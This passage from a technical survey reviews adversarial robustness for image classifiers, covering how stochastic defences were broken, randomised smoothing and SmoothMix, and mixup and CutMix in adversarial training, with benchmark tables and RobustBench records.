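Many random defences fail even without EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with up to 1,000 draws per step. They used only one draw per step and adjusted the step size and number of steps, and their attacks still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. When PGD takes many small steps, each with fresh randomness, the randomness averages out across the steps.

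Gao and colleagues also argue that a random defence loses its effect as the network learns to cope with it. Their simplest example has two classes of points on a line, centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that looks only at the sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, which shifts the points. Their formulas give the following results if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move each point by 0.5:

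| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct points that survive the attack | Correct before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted classifier, many votes | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which rises when the defence is introduced and falls back as the classifier adapts. But the defence lowers the last column, the share of all points that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. In this example, the apparent robustness arises because the defended classifier gets easily attacked points wrong even without an attack.

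Randomness can also help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a defence classifies a particular attacked image correctly 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend fixing the random choices where possible. They tested this on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Accuracy under PGD was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, accuracy matched that of fresh noise, so most of the protection came from the cleaning step.

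### Later defences that randomise the test image

A more elaborate attempt appeared in 2024 under the name "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of the test image at several resolutions, reads predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one very confident layer. It kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, lowered this in stages:

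| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbations computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average did more damage than the first round of gradient averaging, so randomness was not the only thing hiding the adversarial examples. The results cover only 100 images, but a fall of 50 points is much too large to be due to chance. The developer of the defence found a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation, which reset the perturbation limit at each stage of the attack and so allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The table shows the corrected figures.

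*DRIFT* (2025) reports better results for a defence that filters the image. With perturbations limited to 4/255, a ResNet-v2 kept 60.2% accuracy under PGD and 58.7% under AutoAttack, although both attacks averaged gradients over the defence's random choices. On two other networks, accuracy stayed above 50% with DRIFT but fell below 10% with BaRT, an older defence that combines 25 random transformations. The developers ran these tests themselves, at half the usual limit. It took three years for anyone to break BaRT, so DRIFT's figures are weak evidence until the defence has been attacked independently.

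Random augmentation fared worse in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). The paper's method combines predictions from several randomly altered copies of the test image. It helped considerably against perturbations transferred from an undefended network, but only slightly when the attacker averaged gradients over eight sets of altered copies per step.

Averaging also helps attackers who can see only the network's output scores. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, still cut the success rate by at least about 45%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that averaging removes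 random variation but not a constant bias. A defence that always misleads the attacker in the same way can therefore withstand averaging. Such a defence helps only while the network's weights stay hidden, because an attacker who has them can calculate the true gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks when given a defence's paper and code. In the later conference version, the agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Those agents used 2025 models, so current agents would probably break more.

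### Noise that gives a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, which can certify predictions against poisoned training data, can also certify them against changes to the test image. The defender adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to many copies of the image, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning class, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

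R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. At σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the certified radius is 0.64 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, and certifying against that would need p above 99.9%.

The proof works for any network because it depends only on the noise. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap by a known amount. This reasoning fails for mixup inference because the partner images come from a finite pool. A perturbation δ moves every blend by λ·δ to a point the original blends would almost never occupy, and nothing limits how the network responds there. Adding Gaussian noise of scale σ to each blend would restore the guarantee, but this is equivalent to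 adding noise of scale σ/λ to the incoming image before mixing, so the guarantee would come from the noise rather than the mixing.

### Training smoothed classifiers with mixup

Smoothing works well only if the network can classify noisy images, so developers usually train it on noisy images too (*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, 2023). In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) found that smoothed classifiers trained this way were still often very confident in a wrong class for inputs not far from an image they classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, attacks of length up to 5 raised average confidence in the leading wrong class to 82.0%, while confidence in the correct class on unattacked images averaged 66.4%. A large region where the classifier is confident in the wrong class leaves less room for the certified radius around the original image.

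SmoothMix reduces this confidence by mixing each image with an attacked version of itself. It follows the gradient of the smoothed classifier for a few steps, with no fixed limit on the distance, to reach an image x_adv. It then trains on

x̃ = (1−λ)·x + λ·x_adv,  ỹ = (1−λ)·F̂(x) + λ/C

where F̂(x) is the smoothed classifier's current output for x, C is the number of classes, and λ is drawn evenly between 0 and ½. The label moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the image moves towards x_adv. Ordinary mixup trains along lines to other photographs, which an attacker has no reason to follow, but SmoothMix trains along a direction that an attacker would choose.

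Jeong and colleagues certified ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for different perturbation lengths. The "consistency" method trains the network to give similar outputs under different noise.

| Training | Length 0 | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Length 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
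| Adversarial training with noise | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| Consistency | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| SmoothMix with one-step attacks | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% |

A length of 1.75 covers every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel. At that length, the best version guarantees correct answers for 19.8% of test images, whatever the attack. Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.9% accuracy for mixup inference, but only against one particular attack. SmoothMix helped most against large perturbations and was slightly worse than the consistency method at a length of 0.5.

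SmoothMix soon became a common way to train smoothed classifiers, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) lists it among the typical methods. However, SmoothMix's main result was a rise in the average certified radius from 0.720 to 0.737, which required the one-step attacks. Without them, the average was 0.715, lower than the consistency method's.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, object to this measure because it rewards progress on easy images. At σ = 1, raising p from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 76% on another. They found that SmoothMix and similar methods gave more weight to easy images than training with noise alone did, and lowered accuracy on hard ones.

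## Mixing perturbed images during adversarial training

SmoothMix blends each training image with an attacked version of itself to enlarge the region that randomised smoothing can certify. Researchers have also added mixing to ordinary adversarial training, which gives no certificate but is the usual defence when only measured robustness matters. At first they hoped to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, and mixup can do this. Robust accuracy proved harder to raise, but CutMix adds about three points if the defender also averages the network's weights during training, and mixup adds about one.

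### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that a permitted perturbation of each training image can cause. Nobody can find that worst perturbation exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it, typically in seven to ten steps per batch. The trainer then updates the weights once, which means the next batch needs new perturbations. Ten attack steps and one update take eleven gradient calculations per batch, compared with one in standard training.

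Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, 96 of the 98 models had an undefended counterpart of the same or a similar design. Those 96 were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than their counterparts. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only counterparts of the same design.

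A robust network has to classify each image correctly under every permitted perturbation, which takes more capacity and training data than classifying only the original image correctly. It also has to ignore faint patterns that help classify clean images but that an attacker can easily change.

### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by using mixup twice in every training step:

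1. Mix the clean images of the batch in random pairs and compute the loss L_clean on the blends, with mixed labels.
2. Attack each clean image separately with PGD, using its own label.
3. Mix the attacked images in random pairs and compute the loss L_adv on these blends, again with mixed labels.
4. Update the weights to reduce (L_clean + L_adv)/2.

Their adversarial training baseline also averaged a clean loss and an adversarial loss, so the two methods differed only in the mixing. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with α = 1, and attacked the training images with seven PGD steps at a limit of 8/255. The accuracies in the table are calculated from their error rates.

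| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Mixup only | 96.8% | 67.4% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 93.6% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 45.1% |

Adversarial training raised the clean error from 4.43% to 12.32%, and interpolated adversarial training lowered it to 6.45%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The gain in robustness, however, fell from eight points under FGSM to one point under seven-step PGD and zero under twenty-step PGD.

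On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the trade-off was less favourable. Clean error fell from 6.1% to 3.5%, but accuracy under the 20-step attack also fell, from 46.5% to 41.6%. Lamb and colleagues describe the SVHN results as an improvement in robustness, but under this attack only a variant that mixes the network's internal features (Manifold Mixup) improved robustness.

They also attacked a smaller CIFAR-10 network at several perturbation limits. At 1/255, the network trained with mixup was 3.5 points more accurate than the one without it, but at 10/255 it was 3.8 points less accurate. Mixing therefore helped most where the attack was weakest, and part of that gain came from better accuracy on clean images.

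Lamb and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why mixing recovers clean accuracy. Adversarial training needs more data, and blends may act as additional examples. Mixing may also make the network discard details that would only help it to memorise images. To test the second explanation, they froze trained networks and taught a small second network to predict random labels from their features. It fitted 92% of 10,000 random labels using the features of a standard network, 97% using those of an adversarially trained one, and 71% when adversarial training had also included feature mixing. This fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show that discarding those details caused the difference in accuracy.

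They also extended the theorem on mixup and robustness to attacked images. Under similar assumptions, the loss on blends of attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss after a second attack is added to the first. The formula for the second attack's permitted length is the same as for mixup alone, but uses the attacked image and the network's gradient there. This length is again tiny when the image aligns poorly with that gradient. The theorem therefore gives some reason to think that mixing won't undo adversarial training, but it guarantees little additional protection.

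### Later tests of interpolated training

The gain in clean accuracy has held up well in later tests, but measured robustness varies widely. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tested its own implementation of the method on a wide ResNet, with 92.6% clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.0% after ten PGD steps to 36.4% after 1,000. With a competing defence in the same paper, it fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%, and clean accuracy was 90.7%. Lamb and colleagues had also run up to 1,000 steps, at 5/255 on a smaller network, and found that accuracy barely changed after the first twenty.

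Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *AugRmixAT*, obtained much better figures for interpolated training, with 95.3% clean accuracy and 53.5% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.1% and 51.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Their network also had a lower average error under noise, blur and similar corruptions, at 12.3% instead of 22.4%. But some of their attacks were weak. The ten-step attack changed each pixel value by 0.003 per step, so without its tiny random start it could not quite reach its limit of 0.031. It caused fewer errors than single-step FGSM on the network with ordinary adversarial training.

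The network on which Pang and colleagues tested mixup inference was also trained with interpolated adversarial training, and it kept 42.5% accuracy under a 200-step attack. The networks and attacks differ too much for these figures to show whether mixing reduces robustness.

The closest AutoAttack result comes from *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021), which trained a ResNet-18 only on blends of attacked images, leaving out the loss on clean blends. The model's accuracy was 46.6% under a faster version of AutoAttack and 82.5% on clean images, compared with 47.3% and 83.3% for adversarial training without mixing. This suggests that most of the full method's accuracy gain comes from the clean blends rather than the blends of attacked images.

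### The order of mixing and attacking

Interpolated adversarial training attacks the images first and mixes them afterwards. The resulting training example is

[λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂] + [λ·δ₁ + (1−λ)·δ₂]

where the first bracket is the clean blend and the second is what remains of the two perturbations. Suppose that the attack has moved the same pixel by 8 brightness steps in both images and that λ = 0.7. The two changes shrink to 5.6 and 2.4 steps, so the pixel moves by 8 steps if they have the same sign and by only 3.2 if they have opposite signs. At λ = 0.5, opposite changes cancel completely. If the signs agree half the time, the average change at α = 1 is three quarters of the permitted size.

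What remains is also badly aimed, because PGD chose δ₁ to fool the network about x₁ and not about the blend. CutMix keeps the changes at full size but cuts up the patterns they form. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) therefore argues that the attack should come last:

[λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂] + δ

Here PGD computes δ for the finished blend and its mixed label, and can use the full limit.

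Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, compared the two orders for mixup, CutMix and cutout on a small network, ResNet-20. Bunk and colleagues compared them for mixup on ResNet-18. CW in the table is a version of PGD that tries to reduce the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, instead of trying to increase the cross-entropy loss.

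| Network, data and method | Test | No mixing | Attack, then mix | Mix, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, mixup | Clean | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 49.8% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| | AutoAttack | 47.3% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, mixup | Clean | 56.7% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 24.9% | 27.2% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, mixup | Clean | 74.9% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
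| | PGD, 20 steps | 42.1% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| | CW, 20 steps | 40.6% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, CutMix | Clean | 74.9% | 72.2% | 62.6% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 42.1% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| | CW, 20 steps | 40.6% | 44.1% | 48.4% |

Mixing before the attack makes the network more robust to PGD than mixing afterwards, but lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 11 points. For mixup and CutMix on ResNet-20, the advantage under PGD is at most one point. The large gains under CW are misleading, since an attacker can use PGD instead. Accuracy under the more damaging of the two attacks is between 39.9% and 40.9% for every ResNet-20 network in the table, including the one trained without mixing. On ResNet-18, the two-point advantage over no mixing under PGD disappears under AutoAttack.

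The order mattered far more for cutout. Accuracy under PGD was 27.6% when Huang and colleagues blanked out part of the image after the attack, and 36.5% when they did so before it. Blanking after the attack completely removes the perturbation from that part of the image, so the network trains on weaker attacks than it will face.

They looked for an explanation in the images' spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine detail. The perturbations against their adversarially trained network lay mainly in the low frequencies. The network also relied on low frequencies, since its clean accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when they removed all but the central 16 × 16 block of each image's 32 × 32 frequency values. They argue that mixup and CutMix don't help because neither encourages a network to learn from low frequencies. This might explain the lack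 of a benefit, but not the effect of the order.

Bunk and colleagues combined attack and mixing in a single optimisation. PGD changes both original images and λ together to find the blend on which the network does worst. This raised AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 to 48.7%, but lowered clean accuracy to 79.8%. On a much larger network, it improved AutoAttack accuracy only from 52.0% to 52.6%.

They attribute the gain to a larger search region. But with a fixed λ, the region is no larger than when images are mixed before the attack, because if each original can move by up to ε per pixel, the blend can move by up to λ·ε + (1−λ)·ε = ε. Their fixed-λ version still scored 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack than mixing before the attack, so gaps of about a point in these tests may come from chance or optimisation details.

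### Mixing an image with its own attacked version

Adversarial vertex mixup avoids blending unrelated photographs. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, extend the perturbation δ beyond its normal limit to a point they call the adversarial vertex, and train on random points between the image and this vertex:

x_av = x + γ·δ

x̃ = a·x + (1−a)·x_av,  ỹ = a·φ(y, s₁) + (1−a)·φ(y, s₂)

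The share a is uniform between 0 and 1. The function φ(y, s) gives the correct class a weight of s and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used γ = 2, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.1. The label therefore gives the correct class a weight of 1 at the clean image and gives each of the ten classes a weight of 0.1 at the vertex. The ordinary adversarial example lies halfway between them, where the correct class has a weight of 0.55.

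The soft labels are meant to prevent a kind of overfitting. With too few training images, some weak patterns look more reliable than they are. Lee and colleagues showed in a simple linear model that adversarial training then relies on these patterns and gives other weak patterns no weight, although the best classifier for new data would still use those other patterns to some extent. Less certain labels reduce the pressure on the network towards such extreme weights.

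| Training, wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial with soft labels | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

The gain is 12 points under PGD, which is also the attack used in training, but only 6 under CW. Softening the labels without mixing achieves about half the gain under CW, but most of the improvement in clean accuracy seems to come from the mixing.

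The results look less reliable when Lee and colleagues combine their method with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that attacks all the images in a batch together. Accuracy was 81.9% under 100 steps of PGD but 69.5% under 100 steps of CW. This 12-point difference between two attacks with the same limit suggests that part of the robustness is specific to PGD. Changing only the softness of the labels moved accuracy under 20-step PGD between 53% and 82%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not withstand kinds of attack that were not used in training. They tested it with FGSM, PGD, CW and transferred perturbations, but not with AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy could be well below these figures.

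### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

During adversarial training, a network can become worse at resisting attacks on new images while still improving on the training images, a problem called robust overfitting. It typically begins soon after the learning rate drops, while accuracy on clean test images is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that stopping training early was the best remedy. Mixup and cutout slowed the decline, but combining either with early stopping gave no better robust accuracy than early stopping alone.

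Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, suspected that mixing had an unused benefit. If it keeps robust accuracy stable late in training, one can average the weights from many training steps without including bad ones. They kept a running average θ′ of the weights θ, updated after every step:

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1−τ)·θ, with τ = 0.999

The average covers roughly the last thousand steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the paper's batch size. The averaged weights are used only for testing.

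They trained a wide ResNet with 36 million weights, WRN-28-10, for 400 passes. They mixed the images first and attacked the result with ten steps of PGD, an order they found significantly better than the reverse. Their loss was a variant of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability:

ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) + β·D_KL( f(x̃ + δ), f(x̃) )

Only the first term of the loss uses the mixed label. The second term penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the blend and for its attacked version. For each setting, the researchers trained two networks, used 1,024 separate images to select the better one, and tested it with AutoAttack and an additional targeted attack.

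With weight averaging, WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 54.4% using ordinary random crops and 57.5% using CutMix, a gain of 3.1 points. Mixup added only 0.9 points. On WRN-70-16, a network with 267 million weights, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%, the best result at the time without additional images. Ordinary crops helped more than mixing did. WRN-28-10 reached only 49.7% with weight averaging but no augmentation, and 42.3% with neither.

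Random variation can't easily explain the CutMix gain. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, reports that ten repeated runs varied by 0.39 points with crops and 0.24 with CutMix. Mixup's gain is only about twice this variation, so its size is much less certain.

Averaging weights helps more with CutMix than with crops alone, partly because CutMix snapshots make different errors. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a single CutMix run under attack. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified about 888 that the other two got right. Averaging their weights works somewhat like taking a vote among them. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including too many of them weakens the averaged model.

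They found the same pattern when they actually combined the predictions of two separately trained networks. Robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points with crops and by 3.8 points with CutMix.

### Why blended images are a poor fit

The mixed labels probably conflict only slightly with adversarial training. Mixup trains the model's output to change gradually from one image to another, while adversarial training trains it to stay the same within the perturbation limit. But if two unrelated images have pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, an attacker who moves every pixel of one image by 8/255 towards the other covers only about 7% of the distance between them, so the label under mixup would change by at most 0.07. When Bunk and colleagues recalculated each label from the actual position of the attacked blend, robust accuracy rose by only 0.05 points.

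The blended images themselves may cause more trouble. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a robust network needs local details, such as edges and textures, which CutMix preserves inside each patch and mixup blurs together. Mixup worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the original images. CutMix and cutout worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, so a large change to an image is not harmful in itself.

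Their tests of single-image alterations support this explanation. Compared with the typical alteration, inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and strongly reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it by about 4. Both alterations change the local statistics of the image but not its layout.

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, give a more general explanation. They treat augmented images and test images as two different kinds of data and use a known bound from learning theory:

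error on test images ≤ error on augmented images + difference between the two kinds of data + lowest combined error that one network can achieve on both

Augmentation helps if the network learns the augmented images well and they resemble the test images. Both conditions are harder to meet in adversarial training. The network needs spare capacity to learn the augmented images, because it is already learning to resist attacks. An augmented image may also be close to the original in the network's features but far from it in pixels, and the attacker changes the pixels.

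Their own experiments used AutoAugment, which reduced robust accuracy from 50.0% to 48.1% on ResNet-18 and from 55.6% to 54.0% on a larger network. AutoAugment alters colours and shapes without mixing images or labels, so these results are only indirect evidence about mixing. The capacity argument fits the CutMix results of Rebuffi and colleagues, in which ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, while the wide networks gained in both.

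To make strong augmentation useful, Addepalli and colleagues train on lightly and heavily augmented versions of each image together. The network has separate normalisation layers for the two kinds and uses only the layers for lightly augmented images at test time. They report better robust accuracy and large gains in clean accuracy.

### Generated images and current records

The largest improvements have come from more data and larger networks. The longer version of Rebuffi and colleagues' work tested CutMix with additional images from two sources, a million generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set and 500,000 real images from the web.

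| Network | Additional images | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 54.4% | 57.5% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 57.2% | 60.1% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | Generated | 60.7% | 60.7% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | Generated | 63.6% | 64.2% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| WRN-28-10 | Real | 63.1% | 62.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| WRN-70-16 | Real | 65.9% | 66.6% | 90.5% | 92.2% |

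Generated images add about twice as much robust accuracy as CutMix. When training already includes them, CutMix adds 0.6 points on the larger network and nothing on the smaller one. When real images are added instead, CutMix lowers the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point. CutMix raises clean accuracy in every row, by between 0.5 and 1.8 points.

Mixed images probably add less because they stay close to the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images produced by each method and found the most similar image to each among the training images, the test images and the other images produced by the same method. The closest match was a training image for 96% of mixup images and 84% of CutMix images. For the diffusion model's images, it was about equally likely to be a training image (22%) or a test image (20%), so they covered more of the range of images in the test set.

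The records have since risen well above these figures. In July 2026, according to Bunzel, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was MeanSparse WRN-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses a limit of 4/255, MeanSparse Swin-L led with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack. None of the CIFAR-10 entries was published after 2024, and results published elsewhere could be higher.

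The best robust models are still less accurate on clean images than undefended models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.9 points below the best undefended model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models were 13.1 points below. MixedNUTS, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap, mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one rather than mixing images.

Bunzel does not list the augmentation used for each model, so it is unclear from the leaderboard how much image mixing contributed to the current records. The comparisons from 2021 suggest that mixing would add little robustness to a model trained on plenty of generated data, though it might improve clean accuracy by about a point. Even that can't safely be extrapolated to the current leaders, because CutMix's effect on robustness changed sign between the two network sizes when real images were added.

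## Why a good mixing operator is hard to design

Mixup, CutMix and the methods built on them each weaken some attacks but barely affect others. To defend a network reliably, a mixing operator (any rule that makes new training examples out of old ones) would have to break the link between the attacker's signal and the attacker's label, leave enough of each image for the network to learn its class, give the mixture a correct label, and still work when the attacker knows the rule. Most of the many alternatives to plain averaging and random cutting make the labels more accurate or the images more informative, which raises accuracy on clean images but does little against strong attacks.

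### Four demands in conflict

Averaging an image with another, as in mixup inference, weakens the image and the attacker's signal by the same factor. The only new obstacle for the attacker is the partner image, which also makes the original harder to recognise.

Mixing more images makes both effects stronger. Suppose we average k unrelated images with equal weights, and each image's pixel values have a standard deviation of s. In the mixture, one image contributes a standard deviation of s/k, and the other k − 1 together contribute s·√(k−1)/k. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/√(k−1), which is 1 for two images, 0.58 for four and 0.38 for eight. This fits the results on targeted poisoning, where four-image mixup protected better than two-image mixup but lowered clean accuracy by another four points.

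Cutting can remove a small trigger completely while leaving most of the image intact. But a random cut can remove the object and keep the background, which makes the label wrong, and cutting can't remove a pattern that covers the whole image.

Adding noise to an image leaves its label correct as long as the object stays recognisable. The noise can hide a faint perturbation only if it is at least about as large as the perturbation, and noise strong enough to hide a bright patch would hide the image too.

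An attacker who knows the operator can exploit each of these weaknesses by choosing a trigger too large to cut out, a change too strong for the noise to hide, or poisons computed on a network trained with the same mixing. If the mixing weights and cuts are random, the attacker can't predict an individual draw but can still prepare for the average one.

### Two ways to get the label wrong

An average of two images can look like a member of a third class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid images. In their example, a handwritten "1" laid over a "5" looks much like an "8", but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5".

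Suppose a network can't tell equal blends of a 1 and a 5 from real 8s. If both appear equally often in training, the prediction with the lowest average loss is ½ for "8" and ¼ each for "1" and "5". If the blends appear twice as often as the real 8s, all three digits get ⅓, and the network can no longer recognise an 8. More training doesn't help, because the labels contradict each other. Guo and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a blend of two classes is a valid image, since a valid image has exactly one class and the mixed label always includes two.

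It is less clear how often this happens with photographs. Guo and colleagues found that mixup raised test error on four of eight datasets, including from 0.52% to 0.57% on handwritten digits and from 53.0% to 54.9% on a version of ImageNet with small crops. They attribute much of this to intrusion. But the ImageNet result came from a ResNet-18, and small networks tend to gain little from mixup anyway. Chidambaram and colleagues later found that blends of CIFAR-10 images were far from images of other classes.

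*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes mixing only images that are close together, because a blend of two distant images from the same class can fall outside that class's region. Another class is less likely to lie between two nearby images.

CutMix has a different problem, which *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a cat and a dog. CutMix pastes a patch covering 20% of the cat picture onto the dog picture and changes the label to 80% "dog" and 20% "cat". The label is the same even if the patch contains only background. In that case, a network that gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1% has a loss of 0.93 on this image, while one that gives them 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.50. Training therefore rewards the network for treating the background as part of a cat.

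The size of this problem depends on where the objects are. Suppose the cat fills a square in one corner, 0.4 times as wide and high as the picture. The patch is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times as wide and high as the picture, so its left edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.55. It overlaps the cat horizontally with probability 0.4/0.55 ≈ 0.72, and the same holds vertically, so about 48% of patches miss the cat completely. If the cat is in the centre instead, the patch always overlaps it. Many datasets consist mainly of pictures of a large object near the centre, which may be why CutMix works well despite its crude labels.

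### What the original mixup paper tried

In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues compared many alternatives by training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, because mixup worked best with the weaker penalty and standard training with the stronger one. The table shows test errors on clean images.

| Training | Error, weak decay | Error, strong decay |
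|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Mixup, random pairs from all classes | 4.24% | 4.68% |
| Mixup, pairs of near neighbours from all classes | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Random pairs from the same class | 5.23% | 5.55% |
| Near neighbours from the same class | 5.45% | 5.52% |
| Random pairs, label of the larger share only | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Mixing before the first block of layers | 4.44% | 4.51% |
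| Mixing before the second block | 4.56% | 4.61% |
| Mixing before the third block | 5.39% | 5.55% |
| Mixing before the fourth block | 5.95% | 5.43% |
| Mixing just before the final layers | 5.39% | 5.15% |
| Gaussian noise, lowest level | 5.53% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise, highest level | 7.16% | 7.24% |

With the better setting for each method, ordinary mixup lowers the error by 0.94 points. Mixing each image with one of the 200 training images most similar to it should cause fewer intrusions, but it lowers the error by only 0.20 points. Mixing images of the same class gives no benefit, and neither does mixing different classes while keeping only one label. Mixup's accuracy gain therefore depends on blending unrelated classes and splitting the label between them, which is also the step that can produce wrong labels.

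A gap of 0.1 points is ten of the 10,000 test images, so the order of methods with similar errors means little. The experiment also measured only clean accuracy, and an operator that doesn't improve clean accuracy could still disrupt poison. Random noise, for instance, barely helped accuracy at its lowest level and harmed it at higher ones, but it stopped targeted poisoning in later trials by Liu and colleagues.

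### Choosing which parts to keep

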